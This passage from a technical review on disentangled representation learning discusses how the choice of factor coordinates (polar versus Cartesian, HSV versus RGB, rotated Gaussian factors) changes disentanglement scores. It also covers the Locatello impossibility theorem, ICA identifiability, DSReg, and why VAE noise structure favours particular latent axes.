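The experiment shows that a little information from outside the images can change which factors a model learns. It is weaker evidence that the images themselves favour no particular factors. All the successful runs without labels learned x and y. One likely reason is that x and y are independent on a square canvas, so a penalty on total correlation favours them. Distance and angle are not independent there, because about 21 per cent of the positions are more than 64 pixels from the corner, and none of those has an angle near 0 or 90 degrees. WeLa-VAE has the same penalty, so its labels had to counteract that effect, which may partly explain why so many runs failed. Distance and angle would have been independent if the blobs had filled a quarter of a disc instead. Training β-TCVAE on such images would show how much the shape of the canvas contributed to its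 learning x and y.

### A latent that follows speed

The model in Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023), *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, received no polar labels, yet some of its latents fit a list of factors in polar coordinates much better. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* reports the same experiment, with latents that follow an observer's speed.

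Vafaii and colleagues simulated optic flow, the pattern of motion that reaches the eye as an observer moves. The observer looks at a fixed point on a wall while moving, and a separate object moves through the scene. Each sample is a 17 by 17 grid of motion vectors. Eleven factors determine it: two for the point on the wall, three for the observer's velocity, and six for the object's position and velocity. They trained a VAE with 420 latents in 21 groups on the motion vectors alone.

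One latent had a DCI disentanglement score of about 0.38 with velocities in Cartesian form, and about 0.81 when only the observer's velocity was converted to polar form. The object's velocity and the positions stayed in Cartesian form.

A velocity in three dimensions takes three numbers in either system, so both lists can have eleven entries. With eleven factors, a latent scores 0.38 if its importance is spread evenly over 4.4 factors, and 0.81 if it is spread evenly over 1.6. A latent that mattered equally for the three velocity components and for nothing else would score 0.54. Since 0.38 is lower than that, the latent must also have had some connection with other factors, and the polar list doesn't remove that connection completely.

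The Cartesian score is low because speed limits every component of velocity without determining any of them. An observer moving at 1 metre per second can't be moving to the right at 2. Speed therefore gives some information about all three components, as Vafaii and colleagues' plot of mutual information shows. A linear predictor could miss this information entirely, because if the observer moves in all directions equally often, the average rightward velocity is zero at every speed. DCI with such a predictor would then give the speed latent almost no weight in the overall average, whatever that latent's own score.

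Switching to polar coordinates raised this latent's score, but it would lower the score of any latent that follows a single Cartesian component. The model seems to encode velocity in both forms. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* reports that linear regression on all the latents recovered the observer's Cartesian velocity almost perfectly. With 420 latents for eleven factors, some could encode speed while others encode the Cartesian components. So the rise from 0.38 to 0.81 doesn't show that the latents as a whole match polar coordinates better than Cartesian ones.

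On a conference poster about this work, Vafaii and colleagues asked which of the two systems is the "correct" choice and called for a more objective definition of disentanglement. Their conclusion that disentanglement is not part of objective reality is right about the scores, but people using different lists would still agree that the latent follows speed and would disagree only over whether to call it disentangled. The researchers also wrote both lists themselves, so the comparison can't show whether the motion vectors alone could have determined a list.

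The structure of the simulated scene supports including the speed of approach to the wall in the list of factors, but leaves the other entries open. The wall is perpendicular to the z axis and extends without limit along x and y. Movement along z brings the observer closer to the wall, which makes that axis special. Nothing in the scene singles out x or y, because all directions along the wall are equivalent (although the grid of motion vectors has rows and columns). Someone who wanted the list to follow the scene could reasonably choose the speed of approach, the speed along the wall and the direction along the wall, which is partly Cartesian and partly polar.

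### Where a video model computes motion

Coordinates also affect the answer when researchers use lists of factors to find where in a network a computation takes place. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, large networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. At each layer they trained probes, small predictors that estimate a quantity such as velocity from the layer's activity. They mainly used 392 short clips of a ball rolling at constant velocity, covering eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting points for each combination of direction and speed. Another 280 clips showed a ball speeding up from rest.

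With Cartesian probes, velocity became much easier to recover about a third of the way through the network. With polar probes, speed was available from the earliest layers, and direction became available only about a third of the way through. These results are compatible because horizontal velocity equals speed times the cosine of direction, so it can't be recovered from speed alone. But the Cartesian result by itself would suggest that the network works out velocity at that depth, without showing that speed was already available. Joseph and colleagues also object that Cartesian variables "entangle motion magnitude and direction".

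A polar list separates speed from direction, which the network makes available at different depths. This is a better argument for the list than a higher disentanglement score would be, because anyone can check it, whichever list they started with. Joseph and colleagues also found that direction appears deeper in the network than speed when the videos show several objects. They compare this order with biological vision, in which sensitivity to speed appears early and a more general sensitivity to direction comes later.

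The contrast is not clear-cut, however. The clips follow a polar grid that combines every speed with every direction, so speed and direction are independent in them but the Cartesian components are not. For example, a ball with a horizontal velocity of 7 metres per second always has a vertical velocity of zero. Also, because direction is circular, the direction probes in Joseph and colleagues' comparison of internal representations estimate its cosine and sine, which are the two Cartesian components of velocity divided by speed.

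One of their results is also hard to fit into the polar account. Probes could recover Cartesian acceleration with high accuracy from early layers. Horizontal acceleration, like horizontal velocity, has a direction as well as a size, so some information about direction must have been available early in those clips. In the constant-velocity clips, Joseph and colleagues found early signals about direction, but these were tied to particular places in the frame, and small patches carried enough information on their own only in later layers. Whether a probe can recover direction from a given layer therefore depends partly on how it combines the patches.

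The network also doesn't have one unit for speed and another for direction. Joseph and colleagues needed roughly 40 to 50 dimensions to account for direction at the depth where it appears. When they altered the activity along only one of these dimensions, the direction that the probes recovered was still more than 80 degrees from the target, but the error fell below half a degree when they altered all of them together. Individual units responded most to particular directions, spread around the whole circle, so no pair of units represented horizontal and vertical motion either. DCI and MIG would therefore penalise a representation like this whether the factors were listed as speed and direction or as horizontal and vertical motion.

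### Colour as channels, as hue or as names

Colour raises the same problem in three dimensions. Instead of amounts of red, green and blue, HSV uses hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on a colour circle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation is the distance from grey, and value is the strength of the strongest channel. With channels running from 0 to 100:

V = largest channel

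S = (largest − smallest) / largest

H = 60° × (G − B) / (R − B), when red is largest and blue is smallest

Similar formulas give the hue in the other cases. The next table changes an orange in three different ways.

| Colour | R, G, B | H, S, V | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting colour | 100, 60, 20 | 30°, 80%, 100 | orange |
| half as bright | 50, 30, 10 | 30°, 80%, 50 | brown |
| more green | 100, 100, 20 | 60°, 80%, 100 | yellow |
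| less red | 80, 60, 20 | 40°, 75%, 80 | ochre |

Darkening the orange changes one HSV value and all three RGB channels, while reducing its red changes one channel and all three HSV values. Adding green changes one HSV value and one channel. Neither description is simpler for every change, so the choice between them depends on which changes one expects to see. A single latent for brightness is convenient if lamps dim and shadows fall, and a single latent for red is convenient if someone is adjusting the red light in a screen.

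At full saturation and brightness, changing the hue takes the colour from red (100, 0, 0 in RGB) to yellow (100, 100, 0), then through green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. This path is a closed loop along six edges of the RGB cube, and only one channel changes on each edge. A latent that follows hue therefore varies with the green channel between red and yellow, and with the red channel between yellow and green. The loop shrinks as saturation or brightness falls, and it is a single point for a grey, which has no hue, just as the centre of the canvas has no direction.

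The choice of colour coordinates can change scores on 3D Shapes, which lists one hue per surface. Suppose six latents copy its six factors exactly and only hue varies in a surface's colour. DCI disentanglement and MIG are then both 1. If the designers had instead listed red, green and blue for each surface, there would be twelve factors, and each hue latent would matter for three of them. If it mattered equally for all three, its disentanglement score would fall to 0.56 and the overall score to 0.67. MIG would stay at 1, as it did when the designer split "kind" into shape and scale.

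Testing for independence doesn't reliably distinguish RGB from HSV either. Suppose red, green and blue are drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 100. The largest of the three is the value. The other two are equally likely to be anywhere below it, so saturation, which is a ratio, doesn't depend on value. The middle channel is equally likely to be anywhere between the smallest and the largest, so hue doesn't depend on saturation or value. Hue, saturation and value are therefore independent too, which makes this distribution the colour counterpart of the round Gaussian.

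Drawing red, green and blue evenly and independently also makes hue, saturation and value independent, but drawing hue, saturation and value that way doesn't make red, green and blue independent. Half the colours would have a value below 50%, which means all three channels are below 50%, so a low red makes a low green more likely. If Kabra and colleagues drew colours evenly and independently for both versions of Multi-dSprites, both sets of factors are independent in the RGB version, but only hue, saturation and value are independent in the HSV version.

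Colour names are not just a coarse version of hue, since the orange in the table turned brown without any change of hue. A name is a complete factor only if it stands for a single colour in the dataset, as it can when the designer uses a small palette. The choice between names and RGB then also affects the scores. If the palette is the eight corners of the RGB cube, all equally common, three latents that copy the channels get a perfect MIG when the factors are R, G and B, but 0 when the name is the single factor. The score is 0 because all three latents have the same mutual information with the name, as the latents for x and y did with position when it was one factor.

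### Shared ideas of what counts as a concept

In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) argue that it is unrealistic to expect a model to find exactly the factors its designer has in mind, because the right answer depends on how the designer defines them. They give the example of digital colour, which can be represented as RGB or HSV. A model trained without labels has no information about which one the designer wants.

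Zhu and colleagues think people can easily tell an interpretable change from an uninterpretable one because people share general biases about what a concept is, so they don't conclude that every list of factors is equally good. A researcher can build some of these biases into a model without specifying any particular concept. Zhu and colleagues propose two such biases: a concept usually affects a consistent part of the picture, as a fringe affects the top of a face, and the changes it produces usually look simple. On this view, the list depends on observers, but more on what people have in common than on one designer's taste.

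To test the idea about simplicity, Zhu and colleagues took a model of 3D Shapes with one latent for wall colour and one for floor colour. They rotated these two axes so that a step along either one changed both colours. The mixed latents were still independent, so a penalty on dependence couldn't have distinguished them from the originals. They then moved along one axis in small steps and added up the visual differences between successive pictures, as measured by VGG16, an image-recognition network. The total reached a low point whenever the axes lined up with wall colour and floor colour. VGG16 was trained on photographs that people had sorted into categories, so its distances may already reflect some human judgement.

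They turned this total into a score for choosing models without labels and tested it on 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. Across all the models, its rank correlation with DCI disentanglement was 0.44, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.72 when they kept only models with more than four active latents, a limit they set because a model can look simple by ignoring some of the factors. With MIG, it rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Both DCI and MIG here use the dSprites designers' list of factors, so the result suggests that visually simple changes often match the factors those designers chose.

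That is decent evidence for a shared bias against mixtures such as "wall colour plus floor colour". The choice between RGB and HSV is harder, because both describe the wall separately from the floor. People also use more than one description of colour. The same person might ask a shop for brown paint, then for a slightly darker version, and later turn down the red on a screen.

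## Rotating the factors and the impossibility theorem

Gaussian factors are the simplest case in which mixtures of factors, like Zhu and colleagues' blends of wall colour and floor colour, stay independent.

### Turning two Gaussian factors

Suppose a generator draws hearts from two independent factors, z₁ for size and z₂ for horizontal position. Each has a standard Gaussian distribution, so we measure it in standard deviations from its average. Now rotate the factor basis by an angle θ:

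w₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

w₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

At 45 degrees, raising w₁ makes the heart larger and moves it to the right, while raising w₂ makes it smaller and moves it to the right. These factors are odd, but they are just as independent as size and position. Each has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. A second generator can turn w₁ and w₂ back into z₁ and z₂ and then run the first generator, producing the same images with the same frequencies. This holds for any number of Gaussian factors, which *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) calls "genuinely unidentifiable".

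Now suppose a model's latents equal w₁ and w₂, but the dataset lists z₁ and z₂. A linear predictor recovers z₁ as w₁ cos θ − w₂ sin θ, and z₂ as w₁ sin θ + w₂ cos θ. If importance is the absolute size of the weight, each latent has importance cos θ for one factor and sin θ for the other. The DCI formula then gives these scores:

| Angle | Importance for the two factors | Shares | DCI disentanglement |
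|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1° | 1.00, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 10° | 0.98, 0.17 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 30° | 0.87, 0.50 | 0.63, 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |

The score falls quickly because even a small second share in a latent raises entropy steeply. With squared weights as the importance, the score at 10 degrees would be 0.80. At 90 degrees the score is back to 1, because the latents have only swapped places and one has changed sign. Informativeness stays at 1 throughout, as it did with the linearly mixed labels that Eastwood and colleagues tested. Listing the 45-degree mixtures as the factors would swap the scores in the first and last rows.

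### The construction for other distributions

Most benchmark factors aren't Gaussian, and rotating them directly would usually make them dependent. Locatello and colleagues avoid this by converting the factors to Gaussian variables, rotating those, and converting back.

Their theorem starts from two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density p(**z**) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the range of the factors onto itself, with two properties. First, f(**z**) has the same distribution as **z**. Second, ∂f_i/∂z_j is non-zero for every i and j almost everywhere, so a small change in any one old factor changes all the new ones. The proof builds f in four steps:

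1. Replace each factor's value by the probability of a value at or below it. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function to each result, which gives independent standard Gaussian variables.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

All the mixing happens in step 3, since the other steps treat each factor separately. To get infinitely many matrices, Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2**vv**ᵀ, where **v** has length 1, its first entry is √α and its other entries are equal. Each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix without zeros. (These are reflections, but like rotations they leave the Gaussian distribution unchanged.)

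For example, let a heart's x and y each be uniform between 0 and 1, and let step 3 be a rotation by 30 degrees. The table shows what happens to two hearts that differ only in x.

| x, y | as Gaussian values | after the rotation | new factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 1.11, −0.64 | 0.87, 0.26 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.25, 0 | 0.22, −0.13 | 0.59, 0.45 |

Changing x alone has changed both new factors, but over all the hearts the new factors fill the square evenly and are independent, just as x and y are. So on a square canvas, independence is a reason to prefer x and y to distance and direction, but not to these curved coordinates.

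A second generator can undo f and then run the original generator, which gives the same images with the same frequencies. If a representation is perfectly disentangled with respect to the original factors, it is entangled with respect to the new ones. Nobody could tell from unlabelled images, however many they had, which of the two generators produced them.

The argument was not new. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) describes nearly the same proof as well known and adds that the first layer of a decoder could cancel the rotation. Locatello and colleagues cite older results of this kind and say their main addition is to explicitly construct factors that are completely entangled with the originals.

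### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also requires the factors to have a density, and shape doesn't have one because it takes only three separate values. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to dSprites, but a cruder argument does. Since dSprites contains every combination of factor values once, someone could assign the images to the combinations in any order, and the five resulting factors would still be independent. Most of these assignments are absurd, because neighbouring values of a factor would belong to unrelated images. We could exclude them by requiring images to change smoothly with each factor, but that wouldn't exclude the curved coordinates above, which are smooth everywhere inside the square.

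A more important assumption is that any generator is allowed. The second generator has to undo f before it produces anything, so it may be much more complicated than the first, but the theorem applies regardless of complexity. Real generators may have structure that a learner can exploit, so the theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement in practice. Locatello and colleagues, who also trained more than 12,000 models for the same paper, conclude that success needs inductive biases in the models, so that training favours certain solutions, and suitable structure in the data, so that those solutions match the generator.

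The theorem also doesn't imply that a learner will fail to find the original factors. It might find them through luck or a helpful bias, but no one could confirm this from the images alone. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that has labels, sees images in sequence, or can act on the scene and watch what changes.

### One hidden factorization or several true ones

In a short follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) write that **z** and f(**z**) are "equally plausible". In the next paragraph, they say that some model may naturally disentangle "the true **z** instead of f(**z**)". The second phrase suggests that one factorization is true but hidden by the images. The first is also compatible with the view that several factorizations are equally true and nothing is hidden.

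Two different machines can produce exactly the same distribution of photographs if a bead appears in them only as a white dot on black. In one, the bead slides along a horizontal rod, pushed by a motor, while a second motor moves the rod up and down. The motors run independently, and each gives the bead a Gaussian position along its own axis. In the other, the bead floats in a dish. Molecules jostle it at random, and a force pulls it towards the centre equally from every side, so its position also follows a round Gaussian.

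The machine with the rod has a good candidate for a true factorization, because if someone stopped one motor, the bead would keep moving along the other axis only. This would be true even if nobody ever looked at the machine that produced the photographs. In the dish, no pair of perpendicular axes is special. The theorem applies equally to both machines, so we can't use it to work out which kind produced the pictures. It supports the claim that observations alone do not determine the factorization, but it has no bearing on whether anything else in the world does.

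In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) go further, arguing that if nobody can uniquely recover the generating process, its factors lose their significance as explanatory variables, and that if several decompositions are equally valid, the idea of a latent factor becomes "vacuous". This seems right for the dish, where it would be meaningless to talk about the true axes. But the other machine has two motors even if nobody can identify them from photographs.

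### When independence is enough

For some generators, independence does determine the factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent sources from mixtures, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. Its basic version assumes a linear generator, **x** = A**s**, so each observed value is a weighted sum of the sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives the standard result that if at most one source is Gaussian and none is constant, the observations determine the sources up to their order and scale (including sign).

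*Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces this to the fact that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Any rotation that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees puts both factors into both sums, so it preserves independence only if the factors are Gaussian.

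Let x and y be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that the points (x, y) are spread evenly over a square. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the first new coordinate reaches its maximum of about 1.41 only at a corner of the square, where the second must be 0, so the new coordinates are no longer independent.

ICA methods can find the original axes by looking for the least Gaussian directions, because mixtures of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. One measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. For a mixture of the square's two coordinates at angle θ, excess kurtosis is −1.2 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which gives −1.13 at 10 degrees, −0.75 at 30 and −0.6 at 45. The value is farthest from 0 when the direction lines up with x or y. For two Gaussian factors it is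 0 at every angle, so the search can't distinguish the original axes from any others.

ICA's name is therefore a little misleading, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) points out. The factors in classical Gaussian factor analysis are independent too. ICA adds the assumption that they aren't Gaussian, which is enough to determine a rotation.

This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. For non-Gaussian factors their map f is nonlinear, so the second generator is nonlinear even if the first is linear, and ICA excludes it by assuming a linear generator. Once nonlinear generators are allowed, the distribution of each factor no longer helps identify the factors. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains that applying a function to each factor separately can give it any distribution, including a Gaussian one.

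Pictures of moving objects don't have linear generators. If they did, a picture of a heart halfway between two positions would look like the average of the pictures with the heart at each position, but that average shows two faint hearts with a gap between them.

Even with a linear generator, ICA finds the real factors only if they are independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives the example of body height and foot size, which are strongly correlated. Suppose that, in standardised units, foot size is 0.8 times height plus 0.6 times an independent non-Gaussian influence. From measurements of height and foot size, ICA would recover height and the independent influence, which is the part of foot size that height doesn't predict. That part might interest a geneticist, but it wouldn't give a shoe shop the foot sizes it needs.

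So ICA uniquely identifies the independent linear factors, but someone still has to argue that those are the factors we want. Benchmarks can hide this step. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* notes that most datasets have independent factors by design, "which we then consider to be the correct factorization". *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) similarly criticizes VAE variants for conflating learning a disentangled representation with learning one whose components are independent.

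### Defining factors by their effects

Simon and colleagues also reject independence as the definition of a factor. Altitude and temperature are correlated, but they can vary separately, as in a heated room on a mountain. They propose instead that small changes in different factors must change the observation in perpendicular directions (with a further technical condition on how those directions vary), and that every combination of factor values must be possible. They prove that factors meeting these conditions are determined up to their order and a relabelling of each one's values, even when the factors are dependent.

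Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but the theorem still holds, because their result depends on assumptions that the theorem doesn't make. The map f generally doesn't keep the effects of different factors perpendicular. Rotating Gaussian factors can keep those effects perpendicular, but Simon and colleagues exclude that case too, by allowing at most one Gaussian among independent factors or by requiring factors with a bounded range.

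Their experiments show how much recovering the factors depends on the assumptions. They trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks, on data from generators with perpendicular effects. Flows with and without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects fitted the data about equally well, but those without it consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly.

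They illustrate the second condition with a ball on a rectangular field. Polar coordinates have perpendicular effects, just as x and y do, but some pairs of distance and angle fall outside the field, so of the two systems only x and y meet the condition. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, every distance would occur with every angle, and x and y would fail instead. Which coordinates meet the condition therefore depends on where the ball can go, much as independence depends on where the hearts tend to be.

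*Mechanistic Independence* also defines factors by how they act on observations. Its criteria don't depend on how often each combination of factor values occurs, so they give the same factors even if the data are resampled to make those factors dependent.

### DSReg and the choice of one rotation

The Gaussian case applies exactly to some recent models, such as LeJEPA. Instead of reconstructing images, LeJEPA learns to predict its own representation of one observation from that of a related one, such as the next video frame, while a constraint keeps its latents close to a standard Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that if the true factors are independent Gaussians that drift over time in a certain way, the best possible latents are exactly a rotation or reflection of them. Time can help to separate factors in other settings, but here every factor and every mixture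 of factors drifts at the same rate, so the drift doesn't distinguish them.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a new method for choosing among these rotations. It uses each latent's footprint, which is the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that the latent affects anywhere in the data. Suppose one factor affects 100 pixels and another affects a different 50, making 150 links between factors and pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, each mixture affects all 150 pixels, so there are 300 links. The method looks for the rotation with the fewest links.

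The proof needs two assumptions beyond the LeJEPA result. No two factors can have the same footprint, and no fixed mixture of factors can have effects that cancel out at a pixel. The rotation with the fewest links then gives the individual factors, up to order and sign. Footprints can overlap, and one can even contain another. But if two factors have the same footprint, rotating them into each other doesn't change the number of links, so the method can't determine which rotation is correct. In practice, DSReg estimates the effects from neighbouring data points and minimizes the sum of their absolute sizes, which is easier than minimizing the number of links.

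This worked well on a version of 3D Shapes in which Gaussian variables determined the six factors. Rotating LeJEPA's latents raised DCI disentanglement from 0.30 to 0.90 and the average correlation between each factor and its matching latent from 0.64 to 0.92. A linear predictor using all the latents explained 86 per cent of the factors' variance before and after the rotation, since a rotation neither adds nor removes information.

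The dSprites test was harder. Zheng and colleagues limited orientation to a quarter turn because of the shapes' symmetries, but the linear predictor still explained only about 53 per cent of the variance, and no rotation can improve that figure. Since the Gaussian variables behind the factors all have the same variance, the average correlation between each factor and its matching latent can't exceed √0.53, or about 0.73. DSReg reached 0.60 in ten runs. On 3D Shapes the corresponding limit is √0.86, or 0.93, and DSReg almost reached it.

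Zheng and colleagues attribute the dSprites result to the encoder, whose latents were not close enough to a rotation of the true factors. Another reason may be that, over the whole dataset, a heart's x and y have the same footprint, which is every pixel its edge can reach. This violates the assumption of different footprints, so counting links gives no reason to prefer x and y to any rotation of them. The version that adds up sizes may still favor one choice, but the proof doesn't establish which. Zheng and colleagues suggest that factors with identical footprints might not occur in the real world, but the two coordinates of a moving object look like a common example. In 3D Shapes, by contrast, floor hue and wall hue change different parts of the image.

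Where DSReg does choose a rotation, it relies on the coordinates of the observations. Zheng and colleagues report that it fails when random mixtures replace the observed variables, because each mixture combines pixels from different footprints. Those mixtures can contain the same information as the pixels, so DSReg still depends on a choice of coordinates, but for the images instead of the factors. Pixels are less arbitrary than a designer's list of factors, since each pixel records light from a particular direction and objects occupy connected regions. But if each camera reading combined light from the whole scene, nothing would lead DSReg to separate the floor's hue from the wall's.

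## What a variational autoencoder follows when the factors are redescribed

A VAE never sees the designer's factors during training and, unlike DSReg, doesn't search for a rotation of its latents, yet its latents often match those factors fairly well. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) trained several kinds of model on 3D Shapes, each from ten random starting points. The β-VAE had an average MIG of 0.60, compared with 0.06 for a plain autoencoder, which compresses and redraws pictures without adding noise. By the impossibility theorem, the pictures alone can't account for this match, so it must come partly from how the VAE works.

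### Why similar pictures end up as neighbours

Suppose the encoder places a heart at 0.50 on some latent, with noise that has a spread of 0.1. The decoder will often receive a value such as 0.45 or 0.58 instead. If other pictures are encoded at those values, the decoder draws something close to one of them, and the reconstruction loss depends on how much that picture differs from the heart. Training lowers the loss by rearranging the pictures until neighbours in the latent space look alike.

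The VAE also penalises latent distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. This penalty, which the β-VAE multiplies by a number β, keeps the noise large enough for these mix-ups to happen. With too little noise, every picture has its own place and the model works like a lookup table, in which neighbours need not be similar. Michlo, James and Klein (2022), in *Data Overlap*, therefore argue that the penalty only makes it possible for the reconstruction loss to arrange the pictures, and doesn't disentangle anything by itself.

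Their main tool is the perceived distance between two pictures, which is the reconstruction loss if the model draws picture b when it should have drawn picture a:

d(a, b) = L_rec(a, b)

The name is figurative, since the distance is calculated from pixels. The loss is usually the average squared difference between pixel values, so for white shapes on black it is the share of pixels that differ. Two dSprites images that differ in 205 of their 4,096 pixels are 0.05 apart.

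Michlo and colleagues compared the perceived distance between pictures, meaning how much their pixels differ, with the distance between their factor values, counted in steps along each factor. In the usual benchmarks, the two distances mostly increase together. A heart that has moved three pixels overlaps its old position less than a heart that has moved one, so it is farther away by both measures. They also trained β-VAEs on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, and found that distances between the latents resembled the perceived distances. The order of pictures along a latent can therefore match the designer's order, although the model is not given that order.

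Perceived distance also helps predict which factors a VAE will encode. In *Disentangling Action Sequences*, Wu and Wang estimated how high β can go before a VAE stops encoding each dSprites factor. For each factor, the next table shows their estimate and the average perceived distance between two images that differ only in that factor.

| dSprites factor | Average perceived distance | Highest β at which the VAE encodes it |
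|---|---|---|
| y | 0.058 | over 120 |
| x | 0.056 | over 120 |
| scale | 0.025 | 100 |
| shape | 0.021 | 32 |
| orientation | 0.017 | 5 |

The two orders agree. When noise is expensive to avoid, a VAE spends its precision on the factors that change the most pixels.

Michlo and colleagues also note that random pairs of dSprites images are 0.075 apart on average, farther than pairs that differ in a single factor. They take this as a sign that the listed factors are the axes that keep reconstruction errors low. This is weak evidence for the list, because if it had two diagonal coordinates in place of x and y, images that differ in only one coordinate would still be closer together than a random pair.

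### How the noise chooses the axes

Perceived distances determine which pictures should be neighbours in the latent space, but not which way its axes should point, because rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues proved in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) that any rotation also leaves the β-VAE's total loss unchanged. Michlo and colleagues cite this result when they argue that VAEs disentangle by accident.

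However, the theorem assumes that the penalty pulls the latents towards a round Gaussian and that the encoder can rotate its noise along with the latents. Standard VAEs meet only the first condition. Their encoder gives one spread per latent, so it can stretch the noise along the axes but not diagonally. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) showed that this restriction, which they assume people adopted for convenience, makes some rotations better than others.

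A picture of a large wall and a small ball shows why. Let one latent control the wall's brightness and another the ball's. A step along the first changes the picture by 5 units and a step along the second changes it by 1, where a unit is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The two latents affect different pixels. If their noise has spreads s₁ and s₂, the average squared error from the noise is

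25s₁² + s₂²

The penalty rises as the spreads shrink, so the model can't make both tiny. When the noise is small, the part of the penalty that matters here depends only on the product s₁s₂. If that product is 0.01, the lowest possible error is 0.10, with spreads of about 0.045 for the wall and 0.22 for the ball. The model encodes the wall more precisely because the wall affects the picture more.

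Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes each latent change both the wall and the ball. A step along either latent now has a squared effect of 13, the average of 25 and 1, and the lowest error rises to 0.26. Noise on either latent now disturbs the wall, so the model can no longer encode the wall more precisely than the ball. If it could use noise stretched along a diagonal, it could restore the original cloud and bring the error back to 0.10. Mathieu and colleagues' theorem covers that case.

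The preference for certain axes depends on how unequal the effects are:

| Turn of the axes | Effects of 5 and 1 | Effects of 5 and 4 | Effects of 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10° | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Rolínek and colleagues proved more generally that, with the best choice of axes and spreads, small changes in different latents alter the picture in perpendicular directions. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Zietlow and colleagues later proved that in a simplified VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, the latents line up with the PCA axes. For ordinary VAEs, the result holds only locally, around each picture separately.

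Experiments support this explanation. Rolínek and colleagues built a β-VAE whose encoder could produce noise stretched diagonally to the latent axes and trained it on dSprites. On a score similar to MIG, it averaged 0.12, little better than a plain autoencoder (0.09), while the standard β-VAE averaged 0.33. They also trained a linear β-VAE on points spread evenly over a square, where the two factors have equal effects. The latents had a different angle in each run, and the average score was 0.51. Stretching one side of the square by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and a factor of 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

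A designer can also break the symmetry by changing the distribution towards which the penalty pulls the latents. Mathieu and colleagues found that raising β did not improve scores on dSprites when this distribution was a Gaussian of equal width in every direction. Scores rose when they gave it a different width along each latent or used a distribution with heavier tails. This is consistent with the results on diagonal noise, because an ordinary VAE's noise is aligned with the latent axes at any β.

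So the two theorems don't conflict once their conditions are clear. The match with the designer's factors is also easier to explain, because the VAE favours axes along which the picture changes by different amounts and in perpendicular directions. In 3D Shapes, floor hue and object hue are like the wall and the ball, since they change different pixels and the floor covers more pixels than the object.

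### A rectangle that turns the axes

Position is a harder case, because moving a shape sideways and moving it up can change the picture equally. Wu and Wang used a shape for which they don't. In *Disentangling Action Sequences*, they moved a rectangle of 11 by 5 pixels around a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels and trained a β-VAE with β = 50 on the resulting pictures. They made three datasets of 1,600 images each:

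| Dataset | Rectangle | Factors for position |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | horizontal | x and y |
| A2 | horizontal | polar coordinates |
| A3 | turned by 45° | x and y |

On A1, one latent followed movement along the rectangle's long side and another along its short side. These are also the x and y directions. Switching to polar coordinates in A2 did not change the learned axes. Rotating the rectangle in A3 rotated the axes with it, so they no longer matched x and y.

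Wu and Wang conclude that the factors do not determine the learned axes. The comparison of A1 with A2 may be weak evidence for this. If A2 has the same images as A1 with new labels, the result was guaranteed, because a β-VAE doesn't use labels. The comparison is a test only if they also laid out the positions on a polar grid, which their description could mean. A3 is better evidence, because x and y were still independent but the latents followed other directions. For all three datasets, their only evidence is one figure of the learned latents, without scores.

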